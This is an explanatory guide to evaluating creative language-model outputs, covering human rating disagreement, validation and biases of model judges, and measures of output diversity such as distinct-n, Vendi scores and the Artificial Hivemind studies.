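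This is especially useful when each judge sees only part of a large collection. As long as the judges' batches overlap, the model can estimate each judge's severity and adjust for it, so a joke doesn't score lower just because Ben rated it. But it needs enough ratings from each judge to estimate several numbers per person. The basic version also assumes that everyone is judging the same underlying quality. Someone who loves puns on a panel that hates them will get a low or even negative discrimination, as if they were a bad judge.

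### Human ratings in Infinity-Chat

Most preference data sets have only a few judgments per answer, too few to show whether people are divided. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments per example for Infinity-Chat, their data set of open-ended requests from real users. They asked online annotators to rate the overall quality of 15 answers to each of 50 prompts from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. Annotators also compared ten pairs of answers per prompt and could choose a strong preference, a slight preference, or similar quality. These 12,500 comparisons bring the total to 31,250 judgments from 2,296 people.

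Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs they chose every option about equally often. To rank answers by disagreement, the researchers mainly used entropy, which is 0 when everyone picks the same rating and highest when all five ratings are equally common. They then tested how well automatic scores tracked the average human rating, including scores from six reward models and four model-judge set-ups (two language models, each with two sets of instructions).

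| Answers | Correlation for reward models | Correlation for model judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 120 with the highest entropy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 60 with the highest entropy | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 30 with the highest entropy | −0.07 | 0.07 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of scorer match people less well where people disagree. The reward models' correlation with human ratings falls steadily as disagreement rises. The model judges' correlation barely changes until the last row, which has only 30 answers, so chance could move it by 0.3 or more. When the researchers instead ranked answers by the share of annotators who did not choose the most popular rating, the reward models' correlation stayed between 0.32 and 0.38, with no clear decline.

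Some of the decline would happen even with a perfectly fair scorer. Ratings that spread across the whole scale tend to average out near the middle, so the most disputed answers have similar averages, which makes it hard for any scorer to correlate with them. A related test on answers of similar average quality suggests that this effect matters. The reward models' correlation fell to 0.10 when researchers used one selection method to choose the most similar 40% from the whole pool, but only to 0.30 when they applied the same method within each prompt. A better benchmark would be to split the 25 annotators in two and see how well one half predicts the other on the same disputed answers. If people also predict poorly, the low correlation isn't the model's fault.

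In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem without relying on correlations. They trained a reward model to predict annotators' combined scores from 1 to 5. When annotators agreed on the better answer, the model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was still 1.34. An assistant trained with this reward model could therefore learn to serve only one side of a disagreement.

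### Telling noise from taste

Two judges may disagree because their preferences differ or because one of them was tired. Zhang and colleagues argue that differing preferences are usually involved. They studied two preference data sets in which annotators clearly disagreed on 39% and 24% of pairs, and classified the likely causes in a sample of each. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, and "aesthetic taste", which mostly concerned creative writing, in 14% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently, were a factor in 14% and 24%.

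These reasons are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the answers. When one answer is long and the other short, length is an obvious explanation for any disagreement, even one that would disappear if the same people chose again. Researchers can test this directly by asking them to repeat the choice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged pairs of personalized assistant replies, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and slight preferences were less stable than strong ones.

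Suppose, ignoring ties, that each choice matches a person's settled preference with probability $p$. Two choices by that person on the same pair will agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. Two different people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. If an evaluator found that different people agreed 59% of the time, the share of pairs on which their settled preferences matched, $q$, would solve $0.68q + 0.32(1-q) = 0.59$, giving $q = 0.75$. People would disagree on 41% of pairs, but their settled preferences would differ on only 25%.

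With rating scales, the evaluator can separate personal taste from noise by comparing the correlation between different judges' ratings with the correlation between each judge's first and second ratings of the same items. Suppose that for a set of jokes the first correlation is 0.30 and the second is 0.70. About 30% of the variation in ratings then reflects a shared view of the jokes, 40% stable personal taste and 30% noise. If the second correlation were only 0.35, taste would account for about 5% and noise for 65%, and the evaluator should try clearer questions or shorter sessions before theorizing about different audiences.

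Judges need to re-rate only some of the items. The painting study repeated 10 images and 30 pairs per annotator, with at least 5 items between repeated images and 10 between repeated pairs. With gaps this short, the repeated ratings may reflect memory, because a judge who recalls giving a 6 may give another. Waiting a few days is safer. Jokes are rarely as funny the second time, so an evaluator could instead have judges rate several puns one week and different puns the next, and see whether the same people still like puns.

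### When an average hides two audiences

Stable differences of taste can make the average a poor guide. Suppose half the panel likes dark humour and half likes puns:

| Joke | Dark-humour fans | Pun fans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark joke | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| A pun | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| A mild remark about decaf | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The remark about decaf has the highest average rating, although it is nobody's favourite. If a model offered both of the other jokes, every reader would get one they rate 9. Averaging ratings from a larger panel with the same mix of tastes wouldn't reveal this.

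Looking at the full spread of ratings helps, but a single measure of disagreement may miss a split among judges. Entropy, for instance, ignores the distance between ratings. If 25 judges divide almost evenly between ratings of 1 and 5, the entropy is the same as if they divided in the same way between ratings of 3 and 4. The variance is about 4 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

Two clusters of ratings for a single joke could also be a fluke. To check, the evaluator can group judges by their ratings of half the jokes, then see whether the groups disagree in the same way about the other half. If they do, the evaluator should report each group's score and size. This test requires many ratings from each judge, and Infinity-Chat's annotators averaged only about 14 each.

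## Using a language model as the judge

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect for every output, so many evaluators use a language model instead. Wang and colleagues spent about $139, including trial runs, to have a model score 37,500 research ideas for local novelty, or less than half a cent per idea. How useful such scores are depends on how well they match people's judgments, and the match varies a lot between questions.

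### Setting up the judge

The evaluator gives the judge the original prompt and asks it either to score one output or to choose between two. For scoring, the judge needs a rubric that describes each score. In Wang and colleagues' novelty rubric, a 2 means a minor variation on existing work and a 4 means the idea has aspects no existing work contains. For a pairwise choice, the judge can write its verdict, or the evaluator can read the probabilities the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. These probabilities show how close the choice was, and the method works even with base models, which may not follow instructions.

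Rubric scores can cluster at the top of the scale. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone and colleagues had people and a model judge rate 100 human-written and 100 AI-written short stories on 11 dimensions. The judge gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, so we can't use its scores to pick the best one. Pairwise choices avoid this problem but have two others.

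Language model judges often favor an output because of its position. The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the outputs the second time, and average the results. Suppose a judge picks a joke with a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. The average is 0.65, and the gap of 0.30 shows how much position matters. The evaluator should report both numbers, because a judge that always picks the first output averages 0.50 on every pair, and the average alone would make those look like close calls.

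The other is length, since many judges rate longer answers higher. As with human ratings, the evaluator can match lengths or adjust for them, but either approach may also remove some real differences in quality, because a longer story may be better developed.

Even a carefully set-up judge can give unstable results. Lu and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt altered a judge's verdicts, and that three runs on the same item were consistent only 40% of the time. It is best to settle the prompt's wording before seeing any results, then run the judge several times.

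### Comparing the judge with people

To validate a judge, the evaluator has people score the same items on the same questions, then compares the two sets of scores separately for each dimension. One overall figure is not enough, because a judge can agree with people more on some dimensions than on others. In *CLIN*, seven models and five people rated 200 short Persian literary texts. For the human-written half, the models' average correlation with people was 0.40 for originality, 0.34 for creativity, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Checking these judges only on originality would not reveal that their attractiveness scores were almost unrelated to people's.

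A perfect correlation is not a realistic target, because people disagree too. A better standard is how well one more person would do. If any two people's ratings correlate at $r$, one more person's ratings should correlate with the average of $k$ others at about

$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

Wang and colleagues compared their judges' ratings of 20 research ideas with the average ratings of three PhD students. The students' quality ratings correlated with one another at 0.50, so a fourth student's ratings should correlate with their average at about 0.61. The last two columns of this table come from applying standard formulas to the published figures.

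| Dimension | Model judge | Expected for a fourth student | 95% range for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.31 | 0.61 | −0.16 to 0.66 |
| Local novelty | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.86 |
| Global novelty | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

The judge seems worse than another student at assessing quality and at least as good at assessing novelty, but the ranges are too wide to be sure of either. The students also barely agreed about global novelty, so matching their average doesn't show that the judge was right.

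### Why the results differ between studies

Tutone and colleagues' results for the human-written stories look much worse. Agreement between the judge and people was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Part of the difference arises because they used Kendall's tau, which usually gives lower numbers than the Spearman correlation that Wang and colleagues used. For typical data, a tau of 0.23 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.34, so the judges did about equally well on the creativity of stories and the quality of research ideas.

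The gap between surprise in stories and novelty in research ideas is too big for that explanation. A more likely one is that surprise is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues gave the judge and the students the same papers to compare each idea with. Whether an idea goes beyond a dozen or so papers is a fairly concrete question, whereas a story's surprise depends on what each reader expected.

Scores near the top of the scale also make agreement harder to detect. The judge gave the human stories an average creativity score of 4.90 out of 5. If it scored in whole numbers, at most ten of those 100 stories received less than a 5.

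The judge's creativity scores may also measure something different from people's. People's creativity ratings were closely related to their ratings for novelty, surprise and value. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration and had no correlation with its scores for surprise, so it may have been giving higher creativity scores for detail.

The judge also favored AI writing. People gave the human and AI stories similar novelty ratings, 3.03 and 3.18, but the judge gave them 4.20 and 4.90. Authorship was hidden from both the people and the judge. Five different models wrote the AI stories, so the judge seems to favor AI style in general, not just its own.

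But model judges don't always prefer AI writing. Lu and colleagues' judge gave human-written film plots an average of 2.69 and model-written plots 2.02. Tutone and colleagues took their human-written texts from a collection of online forum stories, so the film plots may have been harder to beat. Lu and colleagues' judge also gave accepted and rejected research papers almost identical scores (2.84 and 2.85), even though the researchers had matched the papers on soundness and presentation so that they would differ mainly in contribution.

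### When model judges agree with one another

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often check one model judge against others. Chen and colleagues had five models score 950 responses to 95 prompts for quality and novelty, and each prompt's set of ten responses for diversity. Agreement among the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.59 for quality, 0.65 for novelty and 0.39 for diversity.

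The judges mostly agreed on which prompts drew better or more novel responses. When Chen and colleagues ranked the prompts by average score, correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.59 to 0.91 for quality and from 0.81 to 0.94 for novelty. Diversity was harder to judge, perhaps because the judge has to compare ten texts and give one score. On average, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the main judge in the paper, scored diversity 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than each of the other judges did. It also agreed least with the other judges. The other four were all OpenAI models, so their closer agreement may come partly from similar training.

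None of this shows that the judges agree with people. Suppose two judges score jokes by adding together how funny people find each joke, twice its polish and some random error. If the three are independent and vary equally, the judges' scores will correlate at 0.83 with each other but only 0.41 with people's opinions. Averaging a thousand such judges would remove almost all the random error but not the excessive weight on polish, so the correlation with people's opinions would rise to only about 0.45. This may be why *CLIN* found no consistent improvement from letting three strong models vote or having models debate.

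In Wang and colleagues' data, three model judges agreed fairly well on the local novelty of 750 ideas, with an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.65. One of the three, GPT-5.6 Luna, also scored 277 ideas from RINoBench, a benchmark that supplies reference novelty scores, but its scores correlated at only 0.17 with the reference scores. This estimate is far more precise than the 0.68 from 20 ideas, though the two sets of ideas may differ in how hard they are to judge.

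Model judges can rank items similarly even when some score much more harshly than others. When three leading models scored the quality of 900 ideas, their intraclass correlation was 0.55 for consistency but only 0.20 for absolute agreement. An evaluator should therefore use the same judge for every model in a comparison.

### Does training make judges prefer predictable writing?

The judge has usually had the same kind of training as the model it judges. If that training makes models write more predictably, it might also make them rate predictable writing higher as judges. The judge would then give no credit to a model that learned to write more originally.

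Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. OLMo-2 has a base model, an SFT model, a DPO model and a final model with added reinforcement learning. Zephyr has a base model (Mistral-7B), an SFT model and a DPO model. Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

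The researchers measured predictability with a surprise score, $S$, the natural logarithm of a story's perplexity. They calculated it from the probability that a separate "reader" model gave each token. A lower score means a more predictable story. The reader model has to be given the prompt first, because the opening words of any text are hard to predict without it, which raises the score most for short texts. Without the prompt, an output of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2, about three times the average for full stories scored with their prompts.

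The models wrote more predictable stories after further training. When a base model from the other family scored them, Zephyr's stories were 25% less surprising after SFT and 24% less surprising after DPO than those of its own base model. OLMo-2's were 9%, 7% and 8% less surprising at its three trained stages. By this measure, SFT accounted for the whole drop. But when each family's own final model scored the stories, the DPO stories were even less surprising than the SFT stories.

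**As judges,** they hardly changed. For each pair, the researchers averaged the judge's probability of picking story $x$ over both display orders, then fitted

$$p_x = a + b\,(S_x - S_y) + c\,(\log \text{length}_x - \log \text{length}_y)$$

A negative $b$ means the judge tends to prefer the more predictable story when length is held constant. The table shows $b$ for judges asked which story is better, along with the results of a basic competence test in which each judge chose between an intact story and the same words in random order.

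| Judge | Slope $b$, "better" | Chose intact story as "better" | Chose intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

For the OLMo-2 judges, the surprise scores of the two stories in a typical pair differed by 0.40. With that difference, the base judge was about 2.3 percentage points more likely to pick the more predictable story than if the two had been equally predictable, and the final judge was about 2.8 points more likely. Zephyr's judges slightly favored the less predictable story. Ten prompts are too few to rule out a small change from training. According to the researchers' 95% upper bounds, training could have increased the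 preference for predictable stories by up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

The word "creative" caused a much bigger problem. Both base models passed the scrambled-text test with either question, but every trained model failed when asked which text was "more creative". Most of them tended to answer "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Because of a coding error, the other question read "The more better response is", but the two SFT judges also passed with the grammar corrected.

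This test is easy to pass. When one of two intact stories answered a different prompt, the judges picked the story that fitted the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. Training also made the judges give more weight to length when the question was about creativity. For Zephyr's DPO judge, $c$ was 0.202, so a story twice as long as its rival gained about 14 percentage points (0.202 × ln 2). Training also increased the average gap between the two display orders, from 0.15 to 0.37 in OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 in Zephyr.

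In the main comparison, the two stories in each pair always came from different stages of training, so a judge that seems to prefer predictable writing may just prefer the more polished writing of later stages. To address this, the researchers tried to produce stories from one Zephyr model that were equally good and differed only in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story made no measurable difference. Raising the temperature to 1.3 did, but it also led to incoherence. One story said that a river hadn't existed for centuries and then asked why it was missing from a map. The least predictable of the model's ordinary stories included incoherent ones too. When the two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six. They never ran the judges on these pairs, because a judge that preferred the predictable stories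 might have been right.

### How this fits with evidence of a preference for predictable text

Other studies do find that judges favor predictable writing. According to Nik Khah and Bahreini's summary, Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that judges score text they can easily predict higher than people do, whoever wrote it. This could explain why models often favor their own writing. Tutone and colleagues found that their judge tended to give higher scores to stories it could predict more easily, on all 11 dimensions, including originality and surprise. People's ratings showed a weak tendency in the same direction on most dimensions, so some of the judge's preference may be reasonable.

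These findings are compatible with the Judge Twin study because they concern finished models, whereas Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how the preference changed during training. A judge could start to prefer predictable text when it first learns to predict text, and keep that preference through later training. OLMo-2's results suggest this, since its base model already tended to prefer predictable stories. The Judge Twin study also used two small models that never judged human writing or their own family's stories, where other researchers have found bias. It is good evidence against a large effect of preference tuning on these judges, but it doesn't show that model judges in general are neutral.

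### Judging research proposals: TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

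The consensual assessment technique forbids such discussion. Baig and colleagues reduced the risk of false agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time overall, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was 68% where the researcher reported strong confidence, but that figure comes from only 65 comparisons.

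In each of the final benchmark's 92 pairs, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time, ignoring ties. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked that proposal in 60% of pairs, and the worst did so in about 41%. Random guessing on 92 independent pairs would score between roughly 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best result is borderline. The other 18 models, several of them newer than Fable 5, all had scores consistent with guessing. The pairs also reuse 50 proposals, so the true uncertainty is larger. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more computation, and a similar improvement appeared when it scored proposals one at a time.

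Baig and colleagues identified two reasons for the models' failures. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, against the rubric's instructions. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs written for the same question, but that is a gain of only about three pairs. The small judges in the Judge Twin study had the opposite problem, as their judgments barely depended on whether a story fitted its prompt.

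A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to think. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. This is a reasonable objection to treating the benchmark as a test of research judgment, because it measures how well models predict experts' fairly quick opinions. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study showed that reviewers' opinions of an idea can change considerably once someone has carried it out.

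### A validation routine

Suppose an evaluator wants a model judge to compare two models' lighthouse stories. These checks go from cheapest to most expensive:

1. **Spoil some copies.** Take about 60 stories and pair each with a scrambled copy, then with its own first sentence, then with a story for another prompt. Run the test separately for every question the judge will answer. Nik Khah and Bahreini required the judge to prefer the intact story over the scrambled one at least 80% of the time. A harder test is to insert one contradiction into a fluent story, such as a keeper who dies and later makes tea.
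2. **Swap the order.** Show every pair both ways, average the results and report how often the verdict changes. If it changes on a third of the pairs, position is deciding many of them.
3. **Match the lengths.** Repeat the comparison using only pairs in which the longer story is at most 1.25 times the length of the shorter. If the winning model changes, length may have decided the first result.
4. **Collect human ratings for a sample.** Twenty items are too few. A correlation of 0.50 has a 95% range of about 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 items and 0.34 to 0.63 with 100. The sample should include stories from both models, so that the evaluator can check whether the judge is more generous to one of them. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the judge's novelty scores were 1.17 points above people's for human stories and 1.72 points above for AI stories, an unearned advantage of 0.55 for the AI.
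5. **Report each dimension separately.** Next to each score, give the judge's correlation with people and the correlation expected for one more person. If the judge does about as well as another person on plot novelty but not on surprise, the evaluator can use it for plot novelty and keep paying people to rate surprise.

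## Measuring how varied a set of outputs is

Model judges agree less about diversity than about quality or novelty, so most evaluators calculate diversity from the texts. They usually start with the average distance between responses to the same prompt, but they must choose how to measure distance. Two jokes can differ in their wording or in their underlying idea, and common measures vary widely in how much weight they give each.

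### What each measure counts as different

The simplest measure, distinct-*n*, is based on wording. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) defines it as the number of different *n*-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of *n*-word sequences. If a model tells the same joke ten times, the score is about 0.1.

Embeddings give a rough measure of meaning. The evaluator averages the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of outputs and subtracts the result from 1 to get the average distance.

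The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. For $n$ outputs, the evaluator puts the similarities in an $n \times n$ table, divides every entry by $n$ and finds the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 when all the outputs are identical and $n$ when they have nothing in common. For two outputs with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If $s$ is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.38.

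Another approach is to label the idea in each output and count the labels. NoveltyBench automates a similar kind of grouping. The Vendi formula works with these labels too, using each idea's share of the outputs in place of the eigenvalues. A model that tells two jokes equally often has an effective number of 2, and one that tells the first joke 90% of the time has 1.38. When an evaluator can list every acceptable answer, dividing the effective number by the number of acceptable answers gives a percentage. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure and reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city. A model that always named Valparaíso would score 0.1% if there were 1,000 acceptable cities.

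Three coffee jokes show how these measures can disagree:

- **A:** The coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.
- **B:** After a mugging, my espresso went straight to the cops.
- **C:** The coffee filed a harassment complaint because it got roasted.

B paraphrases A, while C uses most of A's words for a different pun. Suppose an embedding model assigns a similarity of 0.70 to A and B, and 0.80 to A and C because their wording is close.

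| Pair | Distinct-2 | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Different jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.53 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.72 | 0.20 | 1.38 | 2 |

Only the labels rank the pairs correctly. The Vendi score makes the same mistake as the embedding distance because it uses the same similarities.

I invented those similarities, but such mistakes are common.

 

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, had a language model label the ideas in real model outputs. They then compared pairs of answers that shared an idea with pairs that didn't. On the median prompt, the pair that shared an idea had the higher cosine similarity only about 73% of the time.

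A weakness of labels is that someone has to decide how finely to divide the ideas. "Time is an ocean" and "time is a river" could count as one idea or two, and the effective number depends on that choice.

### How the measures compare with human judgment

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tested whether automatic measures can detect differences in content. Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making them as different as possible, then chose one response and rephrased it five times. Both sets had varied wording, but only the first had varied content. Each measure's score was its accuracy at telling the two types of set apart with the best possible cutoff, where guessing would score 50%.

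| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Average of ten human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings did much better than n-grams and came fairly close to human performance. N-grams did best in a different test, detecting the temperature at which a model had written the responses. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes wording, though they tested only GPT-2 and another model of that period.

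In pilot studies, human raters struggled with sets of more than ten responses. They also gave low diversity scores to varied but badly written sets, so Tevet and Berant asked raters to score the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when judging diversity.

Later studies have found many of the same problems. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used Tevet and Berant's data to test a newer measure, based on the probability a language model assigns to the responses. It was 3.7% to 21% less accurate than Sentence-BERT. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), one training method scored relatively lower on diversity with human raters than on the automatic measure, possibly because the raters disliked its stories. A measure the researchers trained for the purpose also matched the human ranking of the methods better than cosine distance did.

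Distinct-*n* is especially easy to inflate. Shuffling the words in ten identical jokes would raise it, but people don't consider shuffled sentences more diverse, as *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a model rewarded for distinct four-word sequences often switched languages or commented on how hard the problem was.

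Chen and colleagues found that model judges, embeddings and n-grams broadly agreed on which generation methods gave more diverse outputs, but agreed less about individual sets of ten responses. An evaluator can therefore be more confident about a large difference between two methods than about which of two sets is more varied.

### The Artificial Hivemind findings

Jiang and colleagues used the name "Artificial Hivemind" for both a model repeating itself and different models giving similar answers. They looked for both patterns in their 125,000 answers from 25 models, with 50 answers per model for each prompt. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, so each token came from the smallest group of most likely tokens with a combined probability of at least 90%.

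For each model and prompt, one study averaged the cosine similarity over all 1,225 pairs of responses. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers matched exactly, such as the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself," which two Qwen models wrote.

Their main example was a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 responses in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver."

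These results make it hard to tell whether a similarity of 0.8 is high. Jiang and colleagues noted that random pairs of responses had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs mostly answered different prompts. Two coffee jokes will be more similar than a coffee joke and an explanation of oxygen, even if the jokes have nothing else in common. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in one version of the paper that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

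### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, using responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. To separate the ideas, they grouped the responses to 50 prompts by their embeddings, and had a language model read the responses to 15 prompts and label the ideas. Grouping by embeddings is partly circular, because they also used embeddings to measure the similarity between the groups.

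| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different embedding groups | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different idea labels | 0.70 | 20% |

A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers share an idea. However, Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. This rate is 1.9 times the rate for pairs from different embedding groups and 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different idea labels, so part of the effect they reported remains.

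The exact ratio deserves some caution because the 61.2% describes responses from one model at a time, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of many models. Some of the gap may therefore reflect each model's own style. Jiang and colleagues also seem to take the 61.2% from a chart of average similarity per prompt, in which case it isn't a share of individual pairs.

Even an exact ratio wouldn't show that models repeat themselves more than people do. The comparison group excludes every pair with a shared idea, so any set of answers that repeats some ideas would probably exceed it, including one written by people.

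Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models. A language model identified what each response compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5% of responses and "weaver" in 13.6%. In the 2,150 responses from Jiang and colleagues' models, the figures were 90.2% for "river" and 3.3% for weaving. The responses were highly concentrated, but around one dominant idea with many rare ones, rather than in two main clusters.

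Many of the rare ideas came from responses in which a few models listed several metaphors. Removing those responses lowered the effective number of ideas in the newer set from 6.2 to 1.9 but raised the share for "river" only to 85.1%, so the effective number was much more sensitive to them than the share was.

Time was also an unusually repetitive topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics and separately labelled each response with one idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the responses about time but only 24% of those about hope. Average similarity across all 15 models was nearly the same for both topics, working out at about 0.70 for time and 0.68 for hope.

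Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. The number would be 1 if each model's responses were completely separate from the others', and about 22 if the 50 responses were drawn at random. This result also lacks a baseline, so it is hard to say whether 8 is a lot without knowing the number for 25 diverse writers.

The two groups also disagreed about remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues' call for solutions "at the model training level," and object that prompting can increase diversity too. When they told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of diversity within each model rose by 66%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. These results support their point that prompts can change the measurements,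 but are weaker evidence that prompts produce more ideas.

### Comparing models with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing human evidence in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a data set that usually had three or more human answers per prompt, then sampled 50 answers from each of 23 open-weight models.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
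|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

The gap between one model and different people matters if many people rely on the same model, but it compares repeated answers from one source with single answers from several. Comparing different models with different people is fairer and gives a gap of 0.093. Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages, with Basque the exception.

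The larger gap, between one model and different people, also appeared when the researchers used two other embedding models and a measure of shared four-character sequences. Model answers were about four times as long as human ones, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the result. They did not repeat these checks for the fairer comparison.

This is good evidence that these models give more similar answers than people do. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from repeated ideas and how much from a shared style. The study also didn't use the same prompts as Jiang and colleagues did, so we still don't know how many people would compare time to a river.

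### Setting up a fair measurement

An evaluator should collect the same number of outputs from every source, because some diversity scores depend on that number. Ten copies of a joke score about 0.1 on distinct-2, while fifty copies score about 0.02. The maximum Vendi score equals the number of outputs, so larger sets can score higher. Average similarity doesn't change systematically with the number of outputs, although small sets give noisier estimates.

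The sampling settings should also match across the sets being compared. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, raising the temperature made the models' metaphors more varied, though still less varied than people's. Evaluators should also check that the outputs make sense. In Davey and colleagues' study, the smallest Gemma models looked diverse in Japanese and Basque because they often produced incoherent text.

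As with human ratings, the best way to control for length is to set it in the prompt. Cutting the outputs afterwards is a crude substitute, because it often means comparing a complete human answer with the opening of a model's answer. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) controls for length in distinct-*n* by drawing 40,000 runs of *n* words at random from each collection.

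Human answers should come from different people responding to the same prompts under the same instructions. The evaluator should keep duplicates, as *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) does, because removing them would make people look more varied than they are. The evaluator should also check that people wrote the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small human comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

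Three human answers per prompt are enough to estimate average similarity over hundreds of prompts, but too few to measure how common an idea is, because the most common idea's share can only be one-third, two-thirds or 100%.

The evaluator should report the most common joke's share of the outputs alongside the average similarity. Suppose two versions of the same joke have a similarity of 0.9 and two different jokes have a similarity of 0.7. One model produces the same joke 70% of the time and a new one otherwise, while another chooses between two jokes with equal probability. The average similarity is about 0.80 for both, but the most common joke makes up 70% of the first model's outputs and 50% of the second's. The evaluator should also report the number of different jokes, since ten requests would typically produce about four from the first model and two from the second.

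## Combining quality and variety in one score

Suppose Models A and B now tell five coffee jokes each, and a judge scores every joke out of 10. Model A tells only two different jokes, the second about coffee getting roasted, while Model B's five are all different.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average | Different jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 (mugging) | 8 (mugging) | 8 (mugging) | 8 (roasting) | 8 (mugging) | 8 | 2 |
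| Model B | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

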